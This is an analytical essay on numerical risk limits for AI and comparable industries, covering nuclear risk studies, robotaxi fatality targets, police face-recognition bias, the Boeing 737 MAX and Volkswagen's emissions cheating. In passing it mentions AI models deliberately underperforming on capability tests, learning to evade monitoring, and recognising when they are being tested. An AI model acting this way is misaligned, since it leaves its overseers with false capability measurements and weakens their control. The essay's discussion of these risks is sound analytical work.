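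Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and instead train it to write better attack software, which would make the model more dangerous without breaking the limit.

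### False comfort or hidden choice?

Critics of numerical risk limits fear that an invented probability would reassure people more than the evidence justifies. This fear is well founded for very small numbers. Suppose a developer uses a risk model to estimate the chance of extinction at one in a billion a year. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model omits something important, and the true risk in that case is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. That is 1,000 times Russell's looser limit, and almost all of the risk comes from the possible omission. To meet the limit, the developer would have to show that the chance of such an omission is below one in a million.

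Such omissions are quite plausible. Murray and colleagues point out that their estimates depend on accurate tests of what an AI can do. Testers may fail to bring out an ability, or the AI may deliberately do badly. The researchers expect that, in a fuller model, uncertainty about the tests' accuracy would outweigh every other factor and affect all the scenarios at once.

The problem is worse because companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, which Koessler and colleagues also discuss. With a limit of $200 million in the ransomware example, a regulator would approve the AI on the first expert's figures and reject it on the second's, so a company could pass by choosing the first expert, even if both experts were honest.

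Supporters of stating probabilities reply that a decision to release a model already implies a judgment about the probability of catastrophe. If releasing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, release makes sense only if the added chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A company that weighs both and releases the model is acting as though it believes the chance is that low. If the company stated this belief, others could ask for its reasons.

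This reply is strong, but it proves less than supporters sometimes suggest. The decision implies only that the company's estimate is somewhere below 1%. A company that expects other people to bear most of the damage might release the model even at 5%, so its decision may reflect whose losses it counts more than the probability. The argument applies better to a government, which is supposed to count everyone's losses when it allows a release.

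Leaving out the number can also bias a decision towards release. Cohere's safety policy excludes the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, because the company considers studies of that risk's likelihood still immature. Cohere had good reason to distrust them, but in practice it treated an unknown probability much like zero.

Stated estimates are most useful where events can prove them wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase ransomware damage tenfold and the damage stays level, the modelers have to find their mistake. Forecasts of extinction can't be corrected this way. Even a long period without a rare event is weak evidence of how likely it is. Thirty years without a certain kind of attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that its yearly chance had been below one in ten, and would be no evidence of the risk after a new AI made the attack easier.

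### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of numerical targets often point out that nuclear engineers also started without a record of disasters. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The Reactor Safety Study traced accidents back to the combinations of faults that could cause them, and traced initial faults forward to their possible outcomes.

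In a simplified case, suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in ten years, both backup generators fail on one in 1,000 of those occasions, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The plant would suffer core damage about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can estimate these rates without waiting for a meltdown, for example by starting the generators every month and counting how often they fail.

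Critics attacked the study, and in 1979 the Commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had found that fairly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the spectacular pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, later that year, began with such faults. Although many of the numbers were poor, the estimates were useful because they showed which faults needed more attention.

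AI developers can hope for the same benefit, but they know much less about their components. A reactor has a fixed design and a limited number of ways to fail, while a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and each new version may add some. Criminals also look for ways around safeguards, and some AI systems have learned to evade monitoring, problems that don't arise with a generator. Adding more factors to a risk model doesn't solve this, because the factors affect each other. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors have ten possible links between pairs, and ten factors have 45. Most current risk models assume that none of these links exist.

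Some parts of the problem do resemble the generators. A company can hire people to try to get past its safeguards and count how often they succeed. SaferAI's review found no company that had set itself a limit on that rate, such as 1%. A regulator could set one without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It might require that fewer than one in 1,000 expert attempts to obtain instructions for a biological weapon succeed. A developer could show this with about 3,000 independent attempts that all fail.

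Even at that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the company would also have to detect and block people who keep trying. The limit would have to become stricter as attackers found new methods. It would cover only people who use the model through the company's own service, not a thief who copied the model and removed the safeguards.

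## Who decides how much harm is tolerable, and who bears it?

A regulator that can measure a failure rate still has to decide how low the rate should be. It can look at the risks people already accept, ask people what they would accept, weigh the cost of safety measures against their benefits, or require a system to match human performance.

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried the first approach in 1969, using accident statistics. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. Britain's tolerability limits make a smaller distinction, allowing workers ten times as much risk as the public. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen name surveys as the alternative to accident statistics.

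Asking people which risks are acceptable can give a different answer from inferring it from accident statistics. In the 1970s, psychologists asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought the current risks were too high. People may put up with a risk because they have no alternative, so accident statistics don't show that they find it acceptable.

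Supporters of cost-benefit analysis distrust public opinion too. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, argue that society overreacts to new technologies and to unlikely but vivid risks, and does too little about familiar dangers such as car accidents. A regulator that followed public opinion might therefore spend far more to save a life from AI than from ordinary traffic. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, considers other explanations for the public's priorities, including aversion to collective disasters and concern about how fairly risk is spread.

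### Five limits for one fleet

The limit depends heavily on the method used to set it. For a robotaxi fleet that drives a billion miles a year, parity with human drivers would mean a limit of 10.9 deaths a year, based on the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

In a survey by Liu, a researcher at Tianjin University, and colleagues, respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* converts this to about three to five deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with 17.4 worldwide. Koopman and Widen add that this level was only "tolerable" in the survey, and that the cars would have to be 100 times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

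Suppose a regulator sets a cost-benefit limit for the fleet, which starts at the human rate, and the owner can buy three upgrades. The first prevents five deaths a year for $20 million, the second prevents two for another $20 million, and the third prevents one for $50 million. If the regulator values preventing a death at $12 million, it would require the first two, which leaves 3.9 deaths a year. At $8 million, it would require only the first.

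A regulator could also adopt a failure limit that another industry already uses. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* starts from the EU's two railway thresholds. The looser one allows one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

| Method | Limit for a billion miles |
|---|---|
| Parity with the average US driver | 10.9 deaths |
| Railway threshold, at 20 miles per hour | 5 dangerous failures |
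| Cost-benefit analysis, with the invented costs above | 3.9 deaths |
| Survey, "tolerable" | 2.2 to 2.7 deaths |
| Survey, "broadly acceptable" | 0.1 deaths |

The loosest limit allows about 100 times as many deaths as the strictest. More data on the fleet wouldn't settle which limit to use, because the methods use different criteria. Parity with human drivers only ensures that replacing them doesn't make the roads more dangerous on average. The cost-benefit limit changes whenever an upgrade gets cheaper.

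### What people demand of machines

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a ride would have to be before they would take it. In the first of three studies, with 1,745 respondents, half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. The median respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. To someone who believes that, a car 10% safer than average would seem less safe than their own driving.

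Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. In the third study, 1,925 online workers wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. This lowered their rating of their own driving by 12 percentile points and made them less demanding of human drivers, but had no detectable effect on what they demanded of self-driving cars.

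These answers concern what people would ride in, which may differ from what they think the law should allow. They were also hypothetical, and people who try a robotaxi may change their minds. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that most surveys ask for an opinion of the technology in general instead of a comparison with human drivers. It also cites a 2018 finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. People who have the risk imposed on them may therefore be less demanding than those who would have to give up driving.

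Newer surveys cover AI more broadly. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. A regulator can't turn that answer into a limit until somebody chooses whether to measure risk per trip or per mile. If a five-mile robotaxi trip had to be as safe as a flight, the limit would be one passenger death per 150 million miles, only about 1.6 times better than the US average for all road deaths. If each mile had to be as safe as a mile of a 1,000-mile flight, robotaxis would have to be more than 300 times better than that average.

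The 4,000 in Noetel's title compares expert forecasts of AI catastrophe with aviation. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times as large would mean an average of 600,000 deaths a year. That average comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster, and limits on ordinary failures in cars or medical software would do little to reduce it.

Noetel also found that 80% of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. The survey is good evidence that Australians want more caution, but weak evidence for any particular level of risk, because someone who prefers 0.5% to 5% may not find 0.5% acceptable.

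### The cost of waiting

Strict limits can lead to more deaths if they delay a system that is already safer than people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000. RAND reports that across the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves compared, waiting for large safety gains never led to fewer deaths in the long term.

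The model assumes that the cars improve faster when more people use them, and that people will buy them. Shariff and colleagues' 11% makes the second assumption doubtful for a car that is only slightly safer than average. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than any delay, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Kalra's spouse co-founded a company that develops autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

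Consumers couldn't buy driverless cars in 2020. Companies ran robotaxi fleets instead, and Waymo achieved its 82% reduction in injury crashes that way. Such a large safety gain didn't require millions of private cars, which weakens the case for allowing cars that are only 10% safer in order to learn faster. But once a system is this safe, delaying it means more preventable deaths. If driverless cars took over 1% of American driving, cars 10% safer than average would save about 35 lives a year, and cars 80% safer would save about 280 if deaths fell as much as injuries have.

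A 10% improvement is also very hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a car 10% safer than human drivers has a lower death rate than they do would take about 22 billion miles, 80 times as many as Waymo has recorded. For a car that is 90% safer, 435 million miles would usually be enough. The looser standard would let cars onto the road sooner only if regulators accepted much weaker evidence.

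### When the average improves and pedestrians die

A hypothetical city has 100 road deaths a year, 70 among people in cars and 30 among pedestrians. After robotaxis replace the cars, deaths fall to 30 among people in cars but rise to 40 among pedestrians. The total falls by 30% to 70, which is within a limit of 80, but pedestrians are a third more likely to die than before, including some who never use a robotaxi.

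Koopman and Widen call this "risk transfer". They cite a European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. The report also suggests that the vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

A separate limit of 30 pedestrian deaths would enforce the first recommendation, but it could increase total deaths. If the city kept the robotaxis off the road until they met the limit, each year of delay would prevent 10 pedestrian deaths but lead to 40 more deaths among people in cars. The city should first look for a measure that protects pedestrians and keeps most of the benefit, such as slower driving near crossings, and a separate limit would give the company a reason to find one. If none exists, the city has to choose between the groups. Starr's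 distinction favours the pedestrians, because passengers choose to ride.

### Police face recognition

British police have faced a similar choice with software that compares pictures of unknown suspects with custody photographs. They make around 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software, made by Cognitec, on a database of about 180,000 images. The software returns a match only if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. The table shows how often it returned a match when the person wasn't in the database, and how often it found the right person when they were.

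| Group | Wrong match, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the rate of wrong matches was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The average for everyone was about 2.7%, so the software would have met an overall limit of 3%. At 0.9 there were no wrong matches, but the software missed more of the people it should have found, and it missed Black people most often. The test included only 60 Black women, so a few faces could account for much of the 9.9%.

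When the software lists the wrong person from the database, that person bears the risk. Officers check each match, and by November 2025 police forces hadn't reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. But human checks can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of people who aren't white. One exception was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail.

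Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting would have left about 10,500 more searches each month without a possible match. Judging that loss properly requires knowing how many of the missing matches were correct.

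Better software can make the choice easier. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that Idemia's replacement software found everyone it should have and made no wrong matches in any group across a range of thresholds.

### A limit for each group

Live face recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera, already has something close to a limit for each group. National police guidance suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who aren't on the watchlist should set off an alert. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applied this figure to the group with the highest rate of false alerts. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the software failed at a threshold of 50 but was judged equitable at 55.

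They also accept differences between groups that aren't statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass. At 55, only three test subjects set off false alerts, even with a watchlist ten times as long, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. The Cognitec test was also small, with roughly 600 searches on Black women who weren't in the database. Finding no wrong matches in that many searches would normally show only that the rate is below about 1 in 200, and this test couldn't establish even that because the pictures came from so few people.

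A regulator could instead require an upper bound on the error rate for every group. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent searches, or 18,000 for six groups (three ethnic groups, each divided by sex). Real use won't provide enough evidence quickly. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science advice office, only 10 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were false.

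A maximum error rate for each group is safer than a rule requiring equal error rates across groups, because a developer could satisfy the equality rule by making the software worse for the people it serves best.

Equal error rates can also produce unequal results when base rates differ. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups walk past a camera, and the watchlist includes 20 people from group A and 5 from group B. In both groups, the software recognises 90% of those on the list and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others.

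- In group A, there are 18 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so 64% are correct.
- In group B, there are 4.5 correct alerts on average and about 10 false ones, so 31% are correct.

To make alerts equally reliable, the false-alert rate for group B would have to fall to about 1 in 4,000. The error rates would then be unequal, and a higher threshold for group B would probably miss more of the people on the list. Using a separate threshold would also require the police to sort faces by ethnicity. With imperfect software, a regulator can't equalise both error rates and the reliability of alerts unless the base rates are the same. For street checks, the false-alert rate is probably the better thing to limit, because it measures an innocent passer-by's chance of being stopped.

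### Does a published rate license harm?

If a regulator allows a robotaxi fleet five deaths a year, critics can object that it has declared five families' losses acceptable in advance. Koopman and Widen's point about negligence, that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle someone to commit one homicide, also applies here.

Supporters of targets reply that refusing to state a rate doesn't lower it. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, though no regulator had declared that number acceptable. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to say which threshold they use for face searches. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't prevent wrong matches, and it makes the threshold harder to challenge.

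The reply is a convincing argument for publishing the rate, but it doesn't show that the harm is fair to the people who suffer it. A limit set in advance exposes many people to a small risk, and they might reasonably agree to it if they benefit. That justification is much weaker for a pedestrian who gains nothing, or for someone killed by a known defect that the company could have fixed cheaply. A target is therefore easier to defend if companies also have a duty to keep reducing risk and to compensate victims.

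People may also object more to harm from a product that is supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Among 10,000 people, that choice leaves 100 more unprotected to spare one from harm by the vaccine. A regulator that considers this preference a bias will set a looser limit for AI than one that considers it a legitimate moral judgement.

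### What a target should mean in court

Lawmakers could make compliance with a target a complete defence against lawsuits. A company would then pay no damages for deaths within the limit. If it had to pay $10 million for each death it caused, it would have a reason to spend up to that much to prevent another, even when it was already within the limit. A complete defence would also rule out the liability for negligent driving that Koopman and Widen want.

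Missing a target shouldn't prove fault in a particular crash. Even if a robotaxi fleet has missed its target, a speeding driver may be to blame for hitting one of its stopped cars. The fleet's failure rate is more useful to a regulator deciding whether the service may continue, while a court should look at what happened in the crash. The rate could still matter in court if the company knew its cars exceeded a limit, such as one on how often they pass school buses, and kept running them unchanged.

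Some victims will be harmed without anyone having been careless. The hypothetical pharmacy app with a cap of five serious poisonings a year could cause all five this way. If it answered 20 million questions that year, compensating each victim with $1 million would cost 25 cents per question. Users would share the cost of a risk they all benefit from, and the company would still gain by reducing it. Compensation wouldn't help people who never discover that the app caused their illness.

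### Who has standing to set the level?

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals by weighing a technology's benefits against its harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have taken over this decision for AI, and that it needs democratic deliberation. Companies would have trouble claiming a public mandate to make it, since only 23% of Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

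Letting a public body decide how much harm is tolerable isn't enough if it decides in private. Police chiefs knew about the bias in their face searches for more than a year before Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found out. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

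Elected lawmakers, or an agency that answers to them and publishes its reasons, have the strongest claim to decide how much harm is tolerable. Engineers can tell them what each level would cost, and companies can supply evidence. The agency should also hear from people who bear the risk without using the product, such as pedestrians and people whose photographs are in a police database. Surveys can help, but the answers depend too much on the question asked for a regulator to take a limit directly from them.

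Having a national parliament set the limit works less well for harms that cross borders. Australia's parliament can set a limit for robotaxis in Sydney, but it has no power over how much risk of catastrophe an American or Chinese developer accepts, even though Australians would bear part of that risk.

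## Have numerical targets made industries safer?

Supporters of numerical targets for AI usually point to aviation. In 1929, commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, airlines today would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year, according to an article on an LSE blog. Fallows, in *Learning from disasters*, counts two deaths in more than ten billion passenger journeys on US airlines over 13 years. (A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.)

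The one-in-a-billion target can't explain all of this improvement, because much of it came first. At 100 miles per hour, one crash per million miles is one per 10,000 hours. When British regulators derived the target for Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million hours, roughly 100 times lower. (The two counts define accidents differently, so the comparison is approximate.)

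### Why airliners are so reliable

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the later improvement doesn't come from proving that aircraft meet the target. Engineers calculate the rate from tests of an aircraft's parts. The tests are useful only if they resemble real flight in every way that matters, and nobody can list all those ways. For example, regulators fire dead birds into running engines, and experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. The calculated rates should therefore be unreliable, but the safety record has matched them for most types of airliner.

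Downer's explanation is that new airliners differ little from earlier ones. Regulators look at how earlier models performed and check that the changes won't make the new one worse. Manufacturers waited decades to adopt electronic flight controls and composite materials, while air forces tried them out. The industry also learns from its crashes. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 after cracks formed at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had missed. Airliners now have rounded windows. Such lessons are often specific to one kind of design, so they stay useful only if the design doesn't change much.

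Concorde departed from that design and had a much worse record, with one fatal crash, in 2000, in about 50,000 flights. If its flights averaged three hours, it flew about 150,000 hours. An aircraft that met the regulators' overall goal of less than one severe accident from system failures in 10 million hours would have had at most a 1.5% chance of such an accident in that time. One crash is weak evidence, and this one wasn't purely a system failure, because debris on the runway triggered it. But it fits Downer's view that a calculation is a poor substitute for experience with similar aircraft.

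The best reply is that a target can make aircraft safer even if nobody can prove that a design meets it, because the permitted failure rate affects how many backups engineers build into a system. Once an aircraft type has flown enough hours, regulators can also compare its record with the target. Cautious design alone would preserve old faults along with old strengths, and somebody has to decide which faults are worth fixing. Manufacturers have used cautious design and numerical targets together for decades, so we can't tell from the accident record how much each contributed to safety.

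### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 189 people in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia.

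Boeing had classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic" on the FAA's scale, so the failure rate only had to be below one in 100,000 flight hours and a single sensor was enough. A false activation during an extreme banked turn was "hazardous", with a limit of one in 10 million. Gates, in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*, explains how Boeing met that limit without a second sensor. It put the chance of an airliner being in such a turn at one in 1,000 and multiplied the two probabilities:

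1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 100 million

According to The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS*, Boeing calculated that a hazardous failure of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight control software, would happen about once in 223 trillion flight hours, or 25 billion years. Boeing had lowered the probability because the relevant flight conditions were rare. An international panel of regulators objected in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that this wasn't standard in the industry. An FAA engineer told Seattle Times reporter Dominic Gates that when engineers assess an engine failure in icy conditions, they assume the aircraft will meet ice at some point, so they don't reduce the probability because ice is rare.

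The aircraft crashed in normal flight, where the "major" classification depended on how quickly pilots reacted. Boeing assumed that they would recognise a false activation within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds the tail would move just over one degree, which pilots could easily correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these reaction times. An article published by SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, reports that one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic.

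Boeing's simulator tests also left out the sensor failure itself. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the pilots faced on the real flights, including a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. On the flight in Indonesia, the tail moved automatically more than 20 times in about six minutes.

The crashes don't show that the sensor failed more often than the rules allowed. The 737 MAX fleet flew 118,000 hours in its first year, so a limit of one failure per 100,000 flight hours would have permitted about one false activation that year. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the limit would have been one per billion flight hours, or about one every 8,500 years if the fleet kept flying 118,000 hours a year. By misjudging the severity, Boeing made the permitted rate 10,000 times too high.

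Boeing also changed MCAS during flight testing. It increased how far the software could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and removed a second condition for activating the software. The safety assessment it sent to the FAA still described the weaker version. An FAA spokesman said the change didn't require a new assessment because it didn't affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight.

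Defenders of aviation's software rules sometimes say that no crash has been attributed to software certified under DO-178, but this is weak evidence that careful software development prevents crashes. The 737 MAX doesn't contradict the claim if "attributed to software" means that the code departed from its specification, because MCAS moved the tail when the sensor reading was high, as Boeing had specified. DO-178 mainly covers whether a program meets its requirements, while a separate safety assessment has to establish whether those requirements are safe. Meeting all 71 objectives for the strictest level of software would probably not have helped, because the extra checks would have compared the code with the same unsafe requirements.

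The 737 MAX also complicates Downer's argument, because keeping a design stable doesn't protect passengers if a small change gives an old part a dangerous new role. Parts of the plane's design date from 1967, and Boeing had kept the sensors from the previous model. Certification focused on what had changed and what the changes affected, so the unchanged sensors got less attention, even though a false reading could now push the nose down.

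After the first Boeing 737 Max crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft's fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected, according to FlightGlobal. The agency had ordered an interim measure but didn't ground the aircraft until after the second crash. The estimate was useful, but no rule required the agency to ground a fleet when the estimated risk was that high.

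### Calculated and actual nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers typically calculate that a reactor will suffer core damage once every 10,000 to 100,000 years. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear accidents, counts 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one in 1,300. Other counts are lower, partly because some treat Fukushima as one accident rather than three. The table shows how many accidents each rate implies over those 14,400 reactor-years.

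| Source of the rate | One accident in | Accidents in 14,400 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations, lower end | 100,000 reactor-years | 0.14 |
| Calculations, upper end | 10,000 reactor-years | 1.4 |
| Lower count of past accidents, cited by Downer | 3,000 reactor-years | 5 |
| Count in *General Conclusions* | 1,300 reactor-years | 11 |

If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of even five or more accidents would be only about one in 60. The world's reactors as a group have almost certainly been less safe than the calculations implied.

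This doesn't establish the rate at any particular plant, because reactors differ much more than airliners do. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that accidents in those designs revealed little about plants elsewhere. Downer points out that, by that reasoning, accident-free years at other plants also reveal little.

American plants haven't had a core-damage accident since the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. But 100 reactors over 40 years provide only about 4,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,300 per reactor-year, which isn't enough to show that plants meet the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000. Risk estimates also depend on who calculates them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* compares industry and NRC estimates of core-damage risk for past events at American plants.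 Both put the risk at 100% for the Three Mile Island meltdown, since it had already happened, but the industry's estimates for the ten most significant events in the review averaged only 11.8% of the NRC's.

This evidence counts more against the calculations than against the targets. Three Mile Island came before the NRC's goals, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were outside its jurisdiction. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), of the NRC's research office, describe risk calculations as a tool to support decisions. The Reactor Safety Study helped in that way despite its poor numbers. But a regulator that approved a reactor because its calculated rate was just below the limit would be relying on precision the method doesn't have.

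### Passing the test without meeting the standard

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States.

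American regulators had already seen something similar in the 1990s, when makers of truck engines programmed the engines to meet the emissions limit at the speeds used in the test and pollute more on long drives. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that the extra pollution came to more than a million tons and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. They conclude that rules about results are only as effective as the tests behind them. Software that defeats emissions controls was already illegal, so another ban wouldn't have helped much, and regulators instead needed a test that the companies couldn't predict.

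In 2014, independent researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from cars on the road. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW averaged at or below it. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in real driving. If the rule had required only "acceptable" emissions, the researchers would have had no legal figure to compare their measurements with. The scandal is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on a predictable test than against setting a limit.

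Meta got a misleading score for an AI model in April 2025 without using software to detect a test. The score came from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and it put Meta's Llama 4 Maverick second in the ranking. Meta disclosed in its announcement of the score that it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, but people could download only a different version. LMArena later ranked that version 32nd.

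Researchers led by a team at the AI company Cohere later reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would still be about 20 points too high on average. A regulator could largely avoid both problems by buying the product that customers use and testing it on new questions. It would still have to deal with models that recognise a test without being programmed to, unlike Volkswagen's cars.

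### Do process-based rules work better?

Coglianese and Crum cite studies of pollution and foodborne illness that suggest process-based rules can reduce harm. But they warn that good results are "never guaranteed", and that firms have to keep updating their plans or their risk management will decay.

*Management-Based Regulation*, an earlier paper by Coglianese and a co-author, examined three cases to work out when rules that require firms to plan should do better than rules about technology or results. Planning rules are most useful when firms differ too much for one design rule and regulators can't easily measure the result. These conditions fit a general-purpose chatbot better than a glucose monitor.

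The certification of the 737 MAX failed in its process as well as its numbers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the aircraft could count as a version of the older 737. It also found that separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so few people could see how dangerous the system was. Some Boeing engineers said the process concentrated on meeting individual requirements, and that people did not necessarily understand the safety reasons behind them.

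Seven weeks after the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation that repeatedly stated there had been "No process violation or non-compliance". Either the process had allowed an unsafe aircraft into service, or Boeing had violated it and the regulator had failed to notice. A numerical limit on crashes would have revealed the problem only after people had died. A better process could have revealed it earlier, for example by requiring Boeing to simulate a failed sensor together with all the warnings it would trigger.

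### Which conditions AI has

Three conditions help explain why some of these efforts worked better than others. Airliners change slowly, so experience with one model is useful for the next. Crashes are hard to hide, and the industry studies near misses too. Independent investigators look for the causes. In the United States, the NTSB investigates crashes but doesn't write the rules or approve aircraft, so it can criticise the regulator, the FAA. It made seven recommendations to the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes.

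Reactors don't meet the first condition, and neither did Concorde. Volkswagen's regulators lacked good information about how much its cars polluted on the road until independent researchers measured it. These are only a few cases, and aviation has other advantages. Airlines and manufacturers can lose a lot of business if passengers think their aircraft are unsafe, while Volkswagen drivers had little reason to notice the pollution.

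AI products meet the conditions to very different degrees.

| Product | Stable design | Reports of failures | Independent investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | mostly | crashes and many near misses | routine after serious accidents |
| Driverless cars | frequent software updates | US crash reports, with gaps | NTSB investigates some incidents |
| Software that predicts sepsis | versions can last for years, but some hospitals tune their own | mostly left to hospitals and researchers | when researchers choose to study it |
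| General-purpose chatbots | new models within weeks | some US states require reports from the largest developers | no agency with a role like NTSB's |

Driverless cars are closest to aviation, because outsiders record many of their crashes and the NTSB can investigate. For chatbots, Coglianese and Crum point to a private organisation that collects reports of AI incidents and suggest moving towards a mandatory, central system. Such a system would help only with failures that somebody notices, such as a deleted database.

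Governments can require reports and set up an investigation agency, but they can't remove the drawback of keeping a design stable. A pharmacy app could use the same version of a language model for three years and build up a useful safety record. Its users would go without three years of improvements, including some that might have prevented mistakes.
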